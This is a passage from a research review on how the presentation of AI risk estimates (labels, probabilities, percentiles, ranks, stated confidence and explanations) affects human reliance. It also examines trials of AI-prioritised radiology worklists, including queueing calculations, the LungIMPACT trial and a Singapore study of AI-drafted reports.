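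Format affected decisions in a simulated hearing on whether to commit an offender as a sexually violent predator. Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, described four levels of Static-99R risk to mock jurors, in words or in numbers. The jurors committed offenders more often at higher levels of risk, but only when the risk was described in words. They also seemed to treat the four levels as two, "low" and "high".

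These studies suggest that a label can make people act on a difference they overlook in numbers, but that people may also exaggerate the risk. In case review, a "high risk" label might therefore reduce under-reliance when the AI is right and increase over-reliance when it is wrong. The label also gives part of the decision to whoever chose the cut-off. Varela and colleagues warn that an evaluator who uses a label may implicitly recommend an action to the court.

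Many professionals prefer percentages to risk labels. In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, a study of a tool that estimates suicide risk after self-harm, 11 clinicians (73%) preferred percentages, but they also wanted guidance on which percentages should concern them. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* argues against using labels alone because they hide differences between people in the same band and can make a calibrated model less calibrated.

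### Clinicians' probabilities depend on the scale

People who estimate probabilities themselves may use the numbers mainly to rank cases. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, asked 137 forensic clinicians to read eight short descriptions of psychiatric patients and estimate the chance that each would harm someone within three years. About half used a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The others used a scale with several extra options below 10%, including 1%, 2% and 5%, and a single option for everything above 40%.

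The average estimate was 41% on the first scale and 19% on the second. But the two groups ranked the patients in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99 between their average estimates. Both groups judged about 33% of patients dangerous and wanted to coerce about 35% into treatment. The clinicians seem to have treated the options as steps on a rating scale. When they estimated a 20% chance of harm, those using the first scale called the patient dangerous 2% of the time, compared with 53% for those using the second.

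These clinicians gave probabilities rather than reading them, so the experiment does not show how a reviewer would respond to an AI's "6%". It does suggest that if a team asks reviewers to choose the probability at which they would open a case, their answers may depend on the options listed. In a similar experiment with 191 people, mostly students, the typical participant began to call patients dangerous at 60% on the first scale and 20% on the second, both about three fifths of the way up the scale. Asking reviewers how many cases they would open to find one problem may work better, although Slovic and Monahan did not test this.

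Slovic and Monahan argue that rank alone "will not suffice", even though the order was stable. One patient came third or fourth of the eight on both scales, but the average estimate was 52% on one and 27% on the other, and they argue that a court should care which figure is right. They recommend basing probabilities on statistical studies. They also suggest that clinicians could place each patient on a scale marked with known patients, much as an AI could rank new referrals among reference cases.

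For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent summaries of real cases to members of a professional association for forensic psychiatry, and 409 replied. The response scale affected their estimates even after they were taught how to make them, and also when they estimated frequencies ("of 100 such patients, how many?"). They also judged a patient to be much more dangerous when the risk was given as a frequency than as a comparable probability, apparently because frequencies evoke more frightening images. Telling a reviewer that "six in 100 families like this one" have a problem might therefore lead her to open more cases than "6%" would, although both state the same absolute risk.

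### Percentiles mistaken for probabilities

Many people read a percentile as a probability. In *Evaluating the impact of a new educational tool*, Driver, Kuo and colleagues (2022) asked 325 college students to imagine getting a genetic risk score for alcohol use disorder. Among those given no explanation, 85.3% understood that a score at the 75th percentile meant above-average risk, but 77.1% also took it to mean that they had more than a 75% chance of developing the disorder. Students who first read a web-based explanation understood the scores better overall. Patients made the same mistake in interviews for *Patient and provider perspectives on polygenic risk scores*, and both they and their doctors wanted to know the absolute risk.

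An analyst reviewing a software flaw who read its 88th percentile rank as an 88% chance of exploitation, when the real chance is about 10%, would overestimate the risk almost ninefold. Ranking the flaw "fifth of 40" gives about the same position in its batch but looks less like a percentage, so it may be safer.

People who see only the absolute risk can make the opposite mistake and take an elevated risk for a low one. In *Attitudes among Parents towards Return of Disease-Related Polygenic Risk Scores*, researchers gave 40 parents a hypothetical report that their child was at high risk of asthma or type 2 diabetes. Without a baseline, parents read risks of 2% and 9.1% as low, as Hsee's work on numbers seen alone would predict. A familiar comparison can help. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, more people answered questions correctly when they also saw the risk from flu.

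When people get only a relative figure, they have to guess the absolute one. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a real BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version reported that eating more mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%. The other reported that 19 in 100 people who ate few mushrooms had the condition, compared with 9 in 100 who ate more.

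Readers of the first version made good guesses as a group, with medians of 17 and 9 in 100, but individual guesses were typically off by 11 points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower. Readers who had seen the absolute figures usually remembered them exactly. Remembering a number is easier than guessing it, but the errors are large compared with the risks. A team cannot count on its reviewers' errors cancelling out, because usually only one reviewer decides whether to open a given case. Readers found the absolute version no less interesting or clear, which removes one common reason for leaving the figures out.

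Relative figures also tend to be more persuasive. *How difference tasks are affected by probability format part 2* (2025), a systematic review of research on health statistics, found that people respond more to a treatment that "cuts the risk in half" than to the same benefit in percentage points. In one experiment that Farmer and colleagues cite, 94% of doctors called a drug effective after reading the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% after reading the absolute reduction. These studies concern the benefits of treatment, so they are only indirect evidence about case review. But "six times the average risk" could well prompt a reviewer to open a referral that she would leave closed if she read "6%, against an average of 1%".

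### AI answers shown with high or low confidence

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) studied how people decide whether to believe an AI, a decision that participants in the earlier experiments did not face. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles and expressed high, medium or low confidence in words.

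On eight puzzles, confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. The researchers reversed this pattern on seven puzzles, and the other five had medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where confidence matched correctness and by only 2 on the reversed ones.

Fregosi and colleagues looked at cases in which a participant's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, and compared the odds of giving up the answer with the odds of keeping it. A value below 1 means that people kept their answer more often. The value was 0.14 when the AI's confidence was low and 0.46 when it was high, so wrong advice was more persuasive when the AI was confident. For right advice, they compared rejecting it with accepting it. The value was 0.53 when the AI's confidence was high and 5.96 when it was low, which means that participants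 rejected right advice given with low confidence far more often than they accepted it.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the AI's confidence was unreliable, but people who simply trusted confident advice and ignored hesitant advice would have produced the same pattern. On the reversed puzzles, all wrong advice came with high confidence and all right advice with low confidence.

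In the matched puzzles, high confidence always meant a right answer, which is a higher standard than calibration. A calibrated AI that is 90% confident is still wrong one time in ten. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to what people could achieve with an ideal confidence signal than to what they would get from a typical calibrated system.

Other experiments confirm that people use an AI's confidence. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), players' final guesses in a card game followed both the AI's stated confidence and their own. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of decision support and found that showing the AI's confidence led people to agree with it more when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence had little effect.

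### Probabilities compared with explanations

An AI can also explain its answer, and which kind of support works better seems to depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first tested 100 people on visual pattern puzzles, in five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the others saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a language model's explanation, a heatmap of the image, or the AI's probability for each possible answer. The study then tested 80 other people on law-school admission questions, with an expert's explanation in place of the heatmap. The AI was right on six of every ten questions.

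| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Rejected right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language-model explanation | 15.8% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 24.2% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law-school questions | Nothing more | 37.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law-school questions | Language-model explanation | 10.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law-school questions | Probabilities | 45.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

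On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes as people who read explanations, but they also rejected correct advice more often. Both differences could be due to chance. Across the four groups with AI help, differences in correcting mistakes narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), and differences in accepting correct advice were well short of it (*p* = 0.210). The groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly either. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, so the two groups did not face the same mistakes.

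On the law-school questions, explanations did better on both measures, and their advantage in final accuracy over every other format was significant. Cohen and colleagues report the same test result, to the second decimal, for correcting mistakes and for accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error. A written argument may be easier to check when the question is about an argument. If so, explanations might help more with a referral that depends on a family's history than with a scan.

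The 16.2% covers only cases in which people replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one. The other 83.8% can include cases in which they rejected the AI's answer but chose another wrong one, so it is not the rate at which people followed the AI.

Which format leads to higher final accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates from the visual puzzles stayed the same, explanations would do better than probabilities once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. At 90%, final accuracy would be about 77% with explanations and 72% with probabilities. People would probably behave differently with a better AI, but a trial should still report the two errors separately because the better format can change with the AI's accuracy. In case review, the two errors also do different amounts of harm, since missing one serious case can matter more than several needless reviews.

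Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In an earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved similar puzzles in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation or heatmap. Their confidence rose only at the last step.

### Confidence stated as a frequency

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested whether wording confidence as a frequency would lead people to rely on AI more sensibly. Fifty people without medical training judged whether 15 skin marks were cancer, before and after seeing answers from an AI that was right on 12 of them. Participants saw no confidence level, the model's raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or the calibrated figure as a frequency. The frequency format turned a confidence of 72% into a statement that the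 AI would call 72 of 100 similar marks benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

People were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher, but only in the frequency group. That group's wording also added a second, lower number, so the effect may not be due to the frequency format alone.

No format significantly changed how often people followed wrong advice. When participants first answered correctly and the AI disagreed, they switched to its wrong answer in 44% of cases with no confidence shown, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the frequency. With only 18 to 24 such cases per group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Paying attention to the AI's confidence could not have helped much, since the AI was 94% confident, before calibration, when it called one of the cancers benign, and most participants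 had recognised that cancer on their own.

Cao and colleagues' totals imply that, across all four formats, people kept a wrong first answer in almost half of the 289 cases in which the AI correctly disagreed. The study did not measure this separately for each format. Over-reliance and under-reliance were thus both common in the same group of people, and a general instruction to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would have reduced one and increased the other.

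### An AI that exaggerates a rare problem

How much people rely on an AI also depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people used two AI tools to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often, although participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe. The researchers chose cases so that each tool was right half of the time, and neither tool showed its confidence.

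With the balanced tool, people abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice 42% of the time and failed to take up correct advice 45% of the time. With the unbalanced tool, they did so 25% and 88% of the time. Its unbalanced mistakes made people more sceptical, so they rejected more of the wrong advice but also ignored most of the correct advice.

Despite their scepticism, advice from the unbalanced tool still made people more likely to choose dengue, and over the 60 cases they began to choose it more often even before they saw the advice. The tool seems to have weakened their sense of the base rate. An AI that overstates the risk of every referral might weaken a child-protection team's sense of the base rate in the same way, and reviewers would then misjudge even the cases they read without it. Reporting ranks instead would avoid giving reviewers inflated figures to learn from, but it is unknown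 whether this would prevent the shift in their judgement.

### The missing comparison of rank and probability

No experiment in medicine, hiring or fraud detection appears to have shown reviewers the same AI output as a rank within a batch and as a probability. This is less certain for content moderation.

The closest studies vary something other than whether uncertainty is reported in relative or absolute terms. In an experiment on online hiring, *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), participants chose four candidates from a ranked list of ten. The experiment compared three ranking algorithms, and participants saw no probabilities. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), fraud analysts reviewed transactions with and without an AI's score. With the score, their average decision time fell from 79 to 51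 seconds, and they wrongly flagged 12% of legitimate transactions instead of 18.7%. They caught about the same share of fraud. However, they worked without the score first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In an earlier test, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), a score also made analysts faster but seemed to make them less accurate (*p* = 0.08).

The format of a score can affect decisions only if reviewers use the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in which admissions officers at a selective college saw one of two scores for each applicant. The scores came from equally plausible models that sometimes disagreed. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to be admitted, but which score an officer saw made little difference to the decision, probably because the officers had reached similar conclusions from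 the rest of the file. A trial of formats should therefore include a group without an AI report, to check whether the report influences decisions.

The other groups in such a trial would see the rank, the probability, or both, from the same AI and for the same cases. Showing both is worth testing because some teams already use something similar. For example, the child-protection tool in *Better Together?* (2025) shows a risk score next to the rate at which children with each score enter foster care. All groups should get the cases in the same order, because if only the rank group had a sorted queue, the researchers could not separate the effect of the rank from the effect of reading the worst cases first.

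Some batches should contain many problems and others almost none, and reviewers should decide when to stop. If everyone had to open exactly ten cases, the best choice would be the same ten whether reviewers saw ranks or probabilities. The trial could instead deduct one point for each case a reviewer opens and award 20 for each problem they catch, as in the ten-case example. That would show whether the rank group opens too many cases in batches with few problems and whether the probability group ignores a 6% case because the number looks small.

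Half of the reviewers should get an AI that overstates the odds sixfold. In the ten-case example, an error that large makes a probability taken at face value less useful than a daily rank. Real reviewers might do better than in that calculation if they learned to discount the AI's probabilities.

The researchers would then compare each group's score with the best score its format allows. Suppose that, on the same ten cases, reviewers given ranks earn 10 of a possible 11.4 points, and reviewers given accurate probabilities earn 11 of a possible 13.2. Probabilities are the better format here because they lead to a higher score, even though reviewers earn a smaller share of the possible points. Training might widen that lead. The trial should also separately count the problems reviewers missed because the AI ranked them low and the correctly flagged cases they left unopened or wrongly closed.

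Both counts depend on knowing which cases really were problems. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports a study in which 51 people labelled medical images with AI help. They over-relied on the AI 15.6% of the time when judged by the original labels for all 50 images, and 7.8% of the time when judged by an independent radiologist's labels for the 27 clear images. Part of the drop may come from leaving out the harder images. The result also depended on how borderline cases were treated, with 354 instances of over-reliance when one borderline grade was counted as healthy and 533 when it was counted as diseased. A trial should set such rules in advance and use labels that do not come from the AI or its training data.

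Such an experiment would also need more people than most of the experiments on AI confidence had. Suppose reviewers with one format leave 30% of problem cases unopened, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20% with the other. The standard formula requires about 290 decisions on problem cases in each group. But decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If each reviewer sees 20 problem cases and the correlation between her decisions is 0.05, each group needs about 566 decisions, or 29 reviewers. If 10% of referrals are problem cases, each reviewer would work through 200 referrals, or five batches of 40.

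Running the trial on closed cases would be cheaper and safer, since no family would wait longer because of the format a reviewer saw. But a team usually knows the outcome only of the referrals that someone investigated. A trial limited to those would leave out the low-ranked cases that nobody opened, where the two formats might differ most. The researchers would need a random sample of past referrals and an independent panel to judge the ones without a known outcome.

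## Trials of AI-ordered reading lists in medical imaging

In most experiments on risk formats, people judged cases in an order that the researchers had chosen. Some hospitals have tested AI systems that change the order, mainly for scans and X-rays. Radiologists eventually read nearly every scan, so a low position usually means a longer wait. In a queue with limited review capacity, though, reviewers may never open a low-ranked case.

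Many departments read scans in order of arrival. An AI system can flag a suspicious scan and let the radiologist decide whether to open it early. It can also reorder the worklist, so that she reaches the scan sooner even if she ignores the flag. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 AI triage devices, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). Most look for one condition, such as bleeding in the brain, and so divide scans into only two groups.

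A flag is a category label, but moving flagged scans to the front of the reading list makes it a crude relative report, because it ranks them above unflagged scans. The studies mostly compare waiting times with and without a flag or a new order. They can show whether AI ordering helps, but not whether a rank works better than a probability.

### What priority costs the other scans

Suppose one radiologist takes an average of 5 minutes to read a scan and is busy 90% of the time. The simplest model of her queue, known as M/M/1, assumes that scans arrive at random and that reading times vary according to an exponential distribution. If ρ is the share of time she is busy and *T* is the average reading time, the average wait before she opens a scan is

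*W* = ρ*T*/(1 − ρ) = 0.9 × 5/0.1 = 45 minutes.

Now suppose an AI flags 20% of the scans, and the radiologist always reads those first, after finishing the scan in front of her. Flagged scans alone keep her busy for ρ₊ = 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The average waits for flagged and unflagged scans are

*W*₊ = ρ*T*/(1 − ρ₊) = 4.5/0.82 = 5.5 minutes

*W*₋ = *W*₊/(1 − ρ) = 5.5/0.1 = 55 minutes.

A flagged scan waits for the radiologist to finish any scan she is already reading. There is a 90% chance that she is reading one, and in this model it will take her another 5 minutes on average, so the average wait is 4.5 minutes. Flagged scans already in line raise this to 5.5 minutes. An unflagged scan waits for all the work ahead of it, which averages 45 minutes, and for any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime. Those take up 18% of its wait, so the total averages 45/0.82, or about 55 minutes.

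The overall average is still 45 minutes (0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 54.9). Each flagged scan is read about 40 minutes sooner, while four times as many unflagged scans are each read about 10 minutes later. Reordering can shorten the overall average only if it moves scans that are quick to read forward, and a scan's urgency seldom depends on how quickly it can be read. Reordering helps patients if a minute's delay does more harm to those with flagged scans than to the others.

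The benefit depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is and how many scans the AI flags:

| Time busy | Scans flagged | Wait without priority | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5 min | 2.8 min | 5.6 min |
| 90% | 20% | 45 min | 5.5 min | 55 min |
| 95% | 20% | 95 min | 5.9 min | 117 min |
| 90% | 60% | 45 min | 9.8 min | 98 min |

Thompson, Levine and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), using more detailed models that included emergencies and a second radiologist. AI triage saved the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. In their models, a radiologist stops reading as soon as a more urgent scan arrives. In the example with 20% flagged, this would cut the wait for flagged scans to 1.1 minutes and raise the wait for the rest to 56 minutes, including time lost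 to interruptions.

### When the AI misses an urgent case

If the AI misses a brain haemorrhage, the scan waits with the unflagged ones. In the example, it would wait 55 minutes, 10 minutes longer than with no AI and ten times as long as if the AI had flagged it. An AI that catches 90% of haemorrhages would still reduce the average wait for patients with haemorrhages from 45 minutes to 10.4, but the one in ten whose bleeding it missed would be worse off than with no AI.

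Patients with an urgent condition that the AI does not look for can wait longer, however accurate the AI is. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled departments that scan for several kinds of stroke, some caused by bleeding and some by a blocked artery. AI triage shortened the wait for the conditions it targeted but could substantially delay other urgent ones. In departments with several AI systems, putting the most time-sensitive condition first generally saved more time for that condition than treating all flagged scans alike. However, patients lower on the list waited longer, including some who also needed quick treatment.

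In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) used a simulation of a Hamburg university hospital to study both average waits and the few very long ones that an average can hide. They measured how quickly 1,408 X-rays arrived and were reported, and how common eight findings were in a sample of 600, then simulated about a million X-rays. The AI sorted them by the most urgent finding it detected, with pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) at the top. In one version, any X-ray that had waited too long moved to the front.

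| Reading order | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-ray, average | Normal X-ray, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 80 min | 890 min | 80 min | 940 min |
| AI order | 36 min | 1,178 min | 114 min | 2,093 min |
| AI order with a waiting limit | 39 min | 979 min | 114 min | 1,412 min |
| Order from an AI that makes no errors | 30 min | 320 min | 132 min | 2,087 min |

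The AI more than halved the average time to a report for pneumothorax, but the longest time rose by almost five hours because some cases that it missed went to the back of the list. Baltruschat and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the AI more sensitive, so that it missed 5% of pneumothoraces instead of 18%, but the longest time rose further, to 1,293 minutes. The longest time can rise even when the AI misses fewer cases, because it depends on a single case. A million X-rays would include about 38,000 with a pneumothorax, so missing 5% would still leave about 1,900 at the back of the list. The share of cases that wait longer than is safe would be a more useful measure.

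The waiting limit worked better and added only about 3 minutes to the average time for pneumothorax. Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that it keeps the longest delay as short as in the original queue. This is nearly true for pneumothorax, but not for all findings. For fluid around the lungs, the longest time rose from 932 minutes in order of arrival to 1,357 minutes with AI ordering and the limit. A much stricter limit would not solve the problem, because nearly every X-ray would reach it and the list would return to order of arrival.

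The simulation probably overstates the AI's performance, because it used AI error rates from a dataset made up mostly of outpatients, while most of the hospital's patients were inpatients. It also assumed that the order of the list did not affect how carefully or quickly anyone read an X-ray.

### How the AI's result reaches the radiologist

In the simulation, the radiologist always followed the AI's order. At the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, Thomas O'Neill and colleagues tested whether radiologists would act on an AI's results if the reading list was not reordered. Between September 2017 and March 2019, they introduced the same brain haemorrhage detector in three ways. The results first appeared in a pop-up on a side monitor, then as a mark in the worklist. In the last phase, the department used the mark to move scans up the list. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell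 Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (Bhalla and O'Connor, 2021) is a commentary on the study.

Neither the pop-up nor the mark alone changed how long scans waited or how long reports took. With reordering, flagged scans waited about 12 minutes and unflagged ones about 15.5. The difference was greatest for scans that doctors had ordered as routine, which otherwise had low priority. Stempniak's *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists' CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times* reports O'Neill's view that time in the worklist was the main cause of slow reports.

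The 3.5-minute gap may overstate the benefit because it compares flagged with unflagged scans, and reordering delays the unflagged ones. In the queue example, the two groups differ by 49 minutes, but reordering gets flagged scans read only 40 minutes sooner. The three phases also ran one after another, so other changes in the department may have affected the result. Still, a plausible explanation for the pattern is that a pop-up helps only if the radiologist notices it, believes it and interrupts her work, while a reordered list gets the scan read sooner even if she does none of these things. Reordering can therefore prevent delays caused by under-reliance on the AI.

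A later study of haemorrhage detection at the University of Alabama at Birmingham also found that pop-ups did not help. Neither speed nor accuracy improved after the hospital introduced them in 2021, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

Worklist flags seemed to shorten reporting times in a small randomized trial, *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (2020). An AI identified suspected bleeding in 122 of 620 head scans, and the system displayed a flag on a random 66 of them. Reports took an average of 73 minutes with the flag and 132 without it. Because the flags were displayed at random, this is a fairer comparison than one between scans with and without suspected bleeding. But the times varied widely, and the researchers tested only for an improvement. With the usual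 test for a difference in either direction, the result would narrowly miss significance (*p* ≈ 0.06).

Reordering seems to help most where scans would otherwise wait for hours. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*, found only 16 sufficiently rigorous studies, only three of which had used AI in patient care. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), another version of the review, reports that in one of these three, the average time to a report for flagged scans fell from 674 to 70 minutes for outpatients and from 390 to 352 minutes for inpatients, but did not change significantly for emergency patients. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* also reports significantly shorter delays for outpatients and inpatients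 but not for emergency cases. Emergency scans already have priority, so AI can reduce their waiting time less.

In *Advanced machine learning in action*, another study in the review, an AI checked 347 routine head scans in early 2017 and moved 94 of them to the urgent list. Radiologists read the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 for those left on the routine list. The review describes this as a reduction from 512 to 19 minutes, which can mislead because the two figures come from different scans in the same period.

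Radiologists found bleeding in 60 of the 94 upgraded scans. Since the AI detected 70% of haemorrhages, about 26 other scans with bleeding must have stayed on the routine list, where half of the scans waited more than eight hours. Those 26 might have waited nearly as long without the AI, but the apparent benefit in the comparison does not include them.

Kiran Batra and colleagues (2023) studied AI reordering of scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at the same Texas centre as O'Neill. According to Yee's *AI reduces report turnaround time for PE-positive CTPA exams*, they compared 1,335 scans from October 2018 to March 2019, before the AI was in use, with 1,166 from the same months a year later, when it was in use.

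The average wait for scans that showed an embolism fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes. Radiologists took about 26 minutes to read and report a scan in both periods, so the whole gain came from opening the scans sooner.

Yee gives times only for scans with an embolism. The AI moved up 148 scans, or 12.7% of the total. If each waited 12 minutes less and the radiologists did the same amount of work, the other 1,018 scans would have waited an average of 1.7 minutes longer. The average delay would be smaller if other kinds of scan in the same list shared it. That seems a small delay in exchange for treating clots sooner, although a before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes of the improvement.

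### LungIMPACT

A faster report helps a patient only if it speeds up their care. LungIMPACT, a large randomized trial in England, followed patients from a chest X-ray to the diagnosis and treatment of lung cancer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,326 X-rays that family doctors requested at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts between July 2023 and December 2024.

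The researchers randomly assigned each working day at each site to have prioritization on or off. On all days, the same AI analysed every X-ray, and staff could see its findings when they wrote their reports. When prioritization was on, the system also sent an alert to the worklist for each X-ray that looked abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. The trial therefore tested only the effect of alerting staff earlier.

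| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritization off | Prioritization on |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The median time to CT was longer than the time to diagnosis because it included many later scans unrelated to the original X-ray. Among CT scans within 14 days, which were more likely to result from the X-ray, the median was 8 days in both groups. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

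Saving 13 hours could not make much difference to a process that took about 45 days. In UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." NHS guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably the same day. According to the trial's register entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), some patients were expected to wait for their results and have a CT scan before going home. But only 88 patients had a same-day scan with prioritization on, and 84 with it off.

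An earlier trial by some of the same researchers suggests that faster reporting can help if the next test can follow promptly. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients straight for a CT scan, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. That trial included only 49 cancers, but its result fits the explanation that LungIMPACT sped up one step and left the later delays in place.

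Woznitza and colleagues say they have shown conclusively that prioritization had no impact on either main outcome. Their evidence is stronger for CT scans, where the plausible effect on time ranges from a 7% reduction to a 2% increase. For cancer diagnosis, it ranges from a 17% reduction to a 16% increase. Prioritization could therefore still speed up diagnosis by about a week, although nothing in the results suggests that it does. The researchers recommend that hospitals leave out worklist prioritization when they introduce AI for this purpose.

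The shorter median reporting time does not show that the average wait fell, because reordering X-rays can lower the median without lowering the average. The median also covers all X-rays, flagged and unflagged, and the trial report does not give separate figures. Three quarters of reports were ready within 93 hours with prioritization, compared with 99 hours without it, which is some evidence against widespread delays for unflagged X-rays. However, reports often took longer than a day, so X-rays from days with and without prioritization may have been waiting together. If flagged X-rays were reported before some from days without prioritization, the comparison would exaggerate the time saved.

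### Cancers that the AI flagged and the radiologist did not

Of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the AI marked as abnormal and the radiologist or radiographer reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days.

| AI's result | Human report | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
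| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

These 53 cases look like under-reliance on the AI, and moving an X-ray up the list could not have helped if the reader dismissed the finding. But the AI looked for 29 kinds of abnormality, and the analysis counted an X-ray as abnormal if the AI reported any of them. In some of the 53, the AI may have marked an enlarged heart or something else unrelated to the tumour. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the human readers. Their analysis was unplanned and combines days with and without prioritization. Cancers that are hard to see on an X-ray would probably take longer to diagnose in any case.

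Accepting every AI finding would have created a lot of work. The AI and the human report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, about 19%. The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. A probability for each finding might have helped readers decide which disagreements deserved a second look, but the trial did not test this.

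### Reordering combined with AI-drafted reports

A study from Singapore reports a much larger gain in speed, but it tested AI ordering and AI-drafted reports together. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI, using a tool that drafted the reports.

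The median time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 676 to 56 minutes. It fell from 563 to 19 minutes for the 28 critical X-rays and from 672 to 64 minutes for normal ones. Reordering alone could not have produced this result, because moving critical X-rays forward should have made normal ones wait longer. The drafts contributed, since the median time spent on each report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

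The drafts do not seem to explain the whole gain. The average time spent on a report fell by 77%, and waiting times should have fallen by about as much if the radiologists had worked through the list without pauses. But the average time to a finished report fell by 91%. Sridharan and colleagues mention less administrative delay as another possible cause, and interruptions may also have differed between the sessions. The gap between critical and normal X-rays in the second session, 19 against 64 minutes, is better evidence of the ordering's effect. The difference was not significant before the AI was introduced.

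### What the order does to accuracy

A radiologist who knows that an AI has sorted the list can treat a low position as a sign that a scan is normal. In LungIMPACT, staff received alerts about suspicious X-rays. In Singapore, radiologists could see each X-ray's urgency level, and O'Neill's reordering relied on a visible mark. These studies therefore cannot separate the effect of reading a scan later from the effect of knowing that the AI found nothing.

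Sorting also makes problems rarer further down the list, where the low-prevalence effect could lead a radiologist to miss more of them. Suppose 10% of head scans show bleeding, and an AI flags 20% of all scans, including 90% of those with bleeding. Bleeding then appears in 45% of the flagged scans and 1.25% of the rest.

The Singapore study gives some reason for concern. With AI, radiologists finished half of the reports on normal X-rays within 12 seconds. They removed at least one of the AI's findings in 47% of all cases but added one in only 3%. Sridharan and colleagues take the removals as a sign that the radiologists remained critical. However, removing a finding only requires checking something the AI has pointed out. The radiologists may have added so few findings because the AI missed very little or because they overlooked what it missed. The study cannot distinguish between these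 explanations because it did not assess accuracy.

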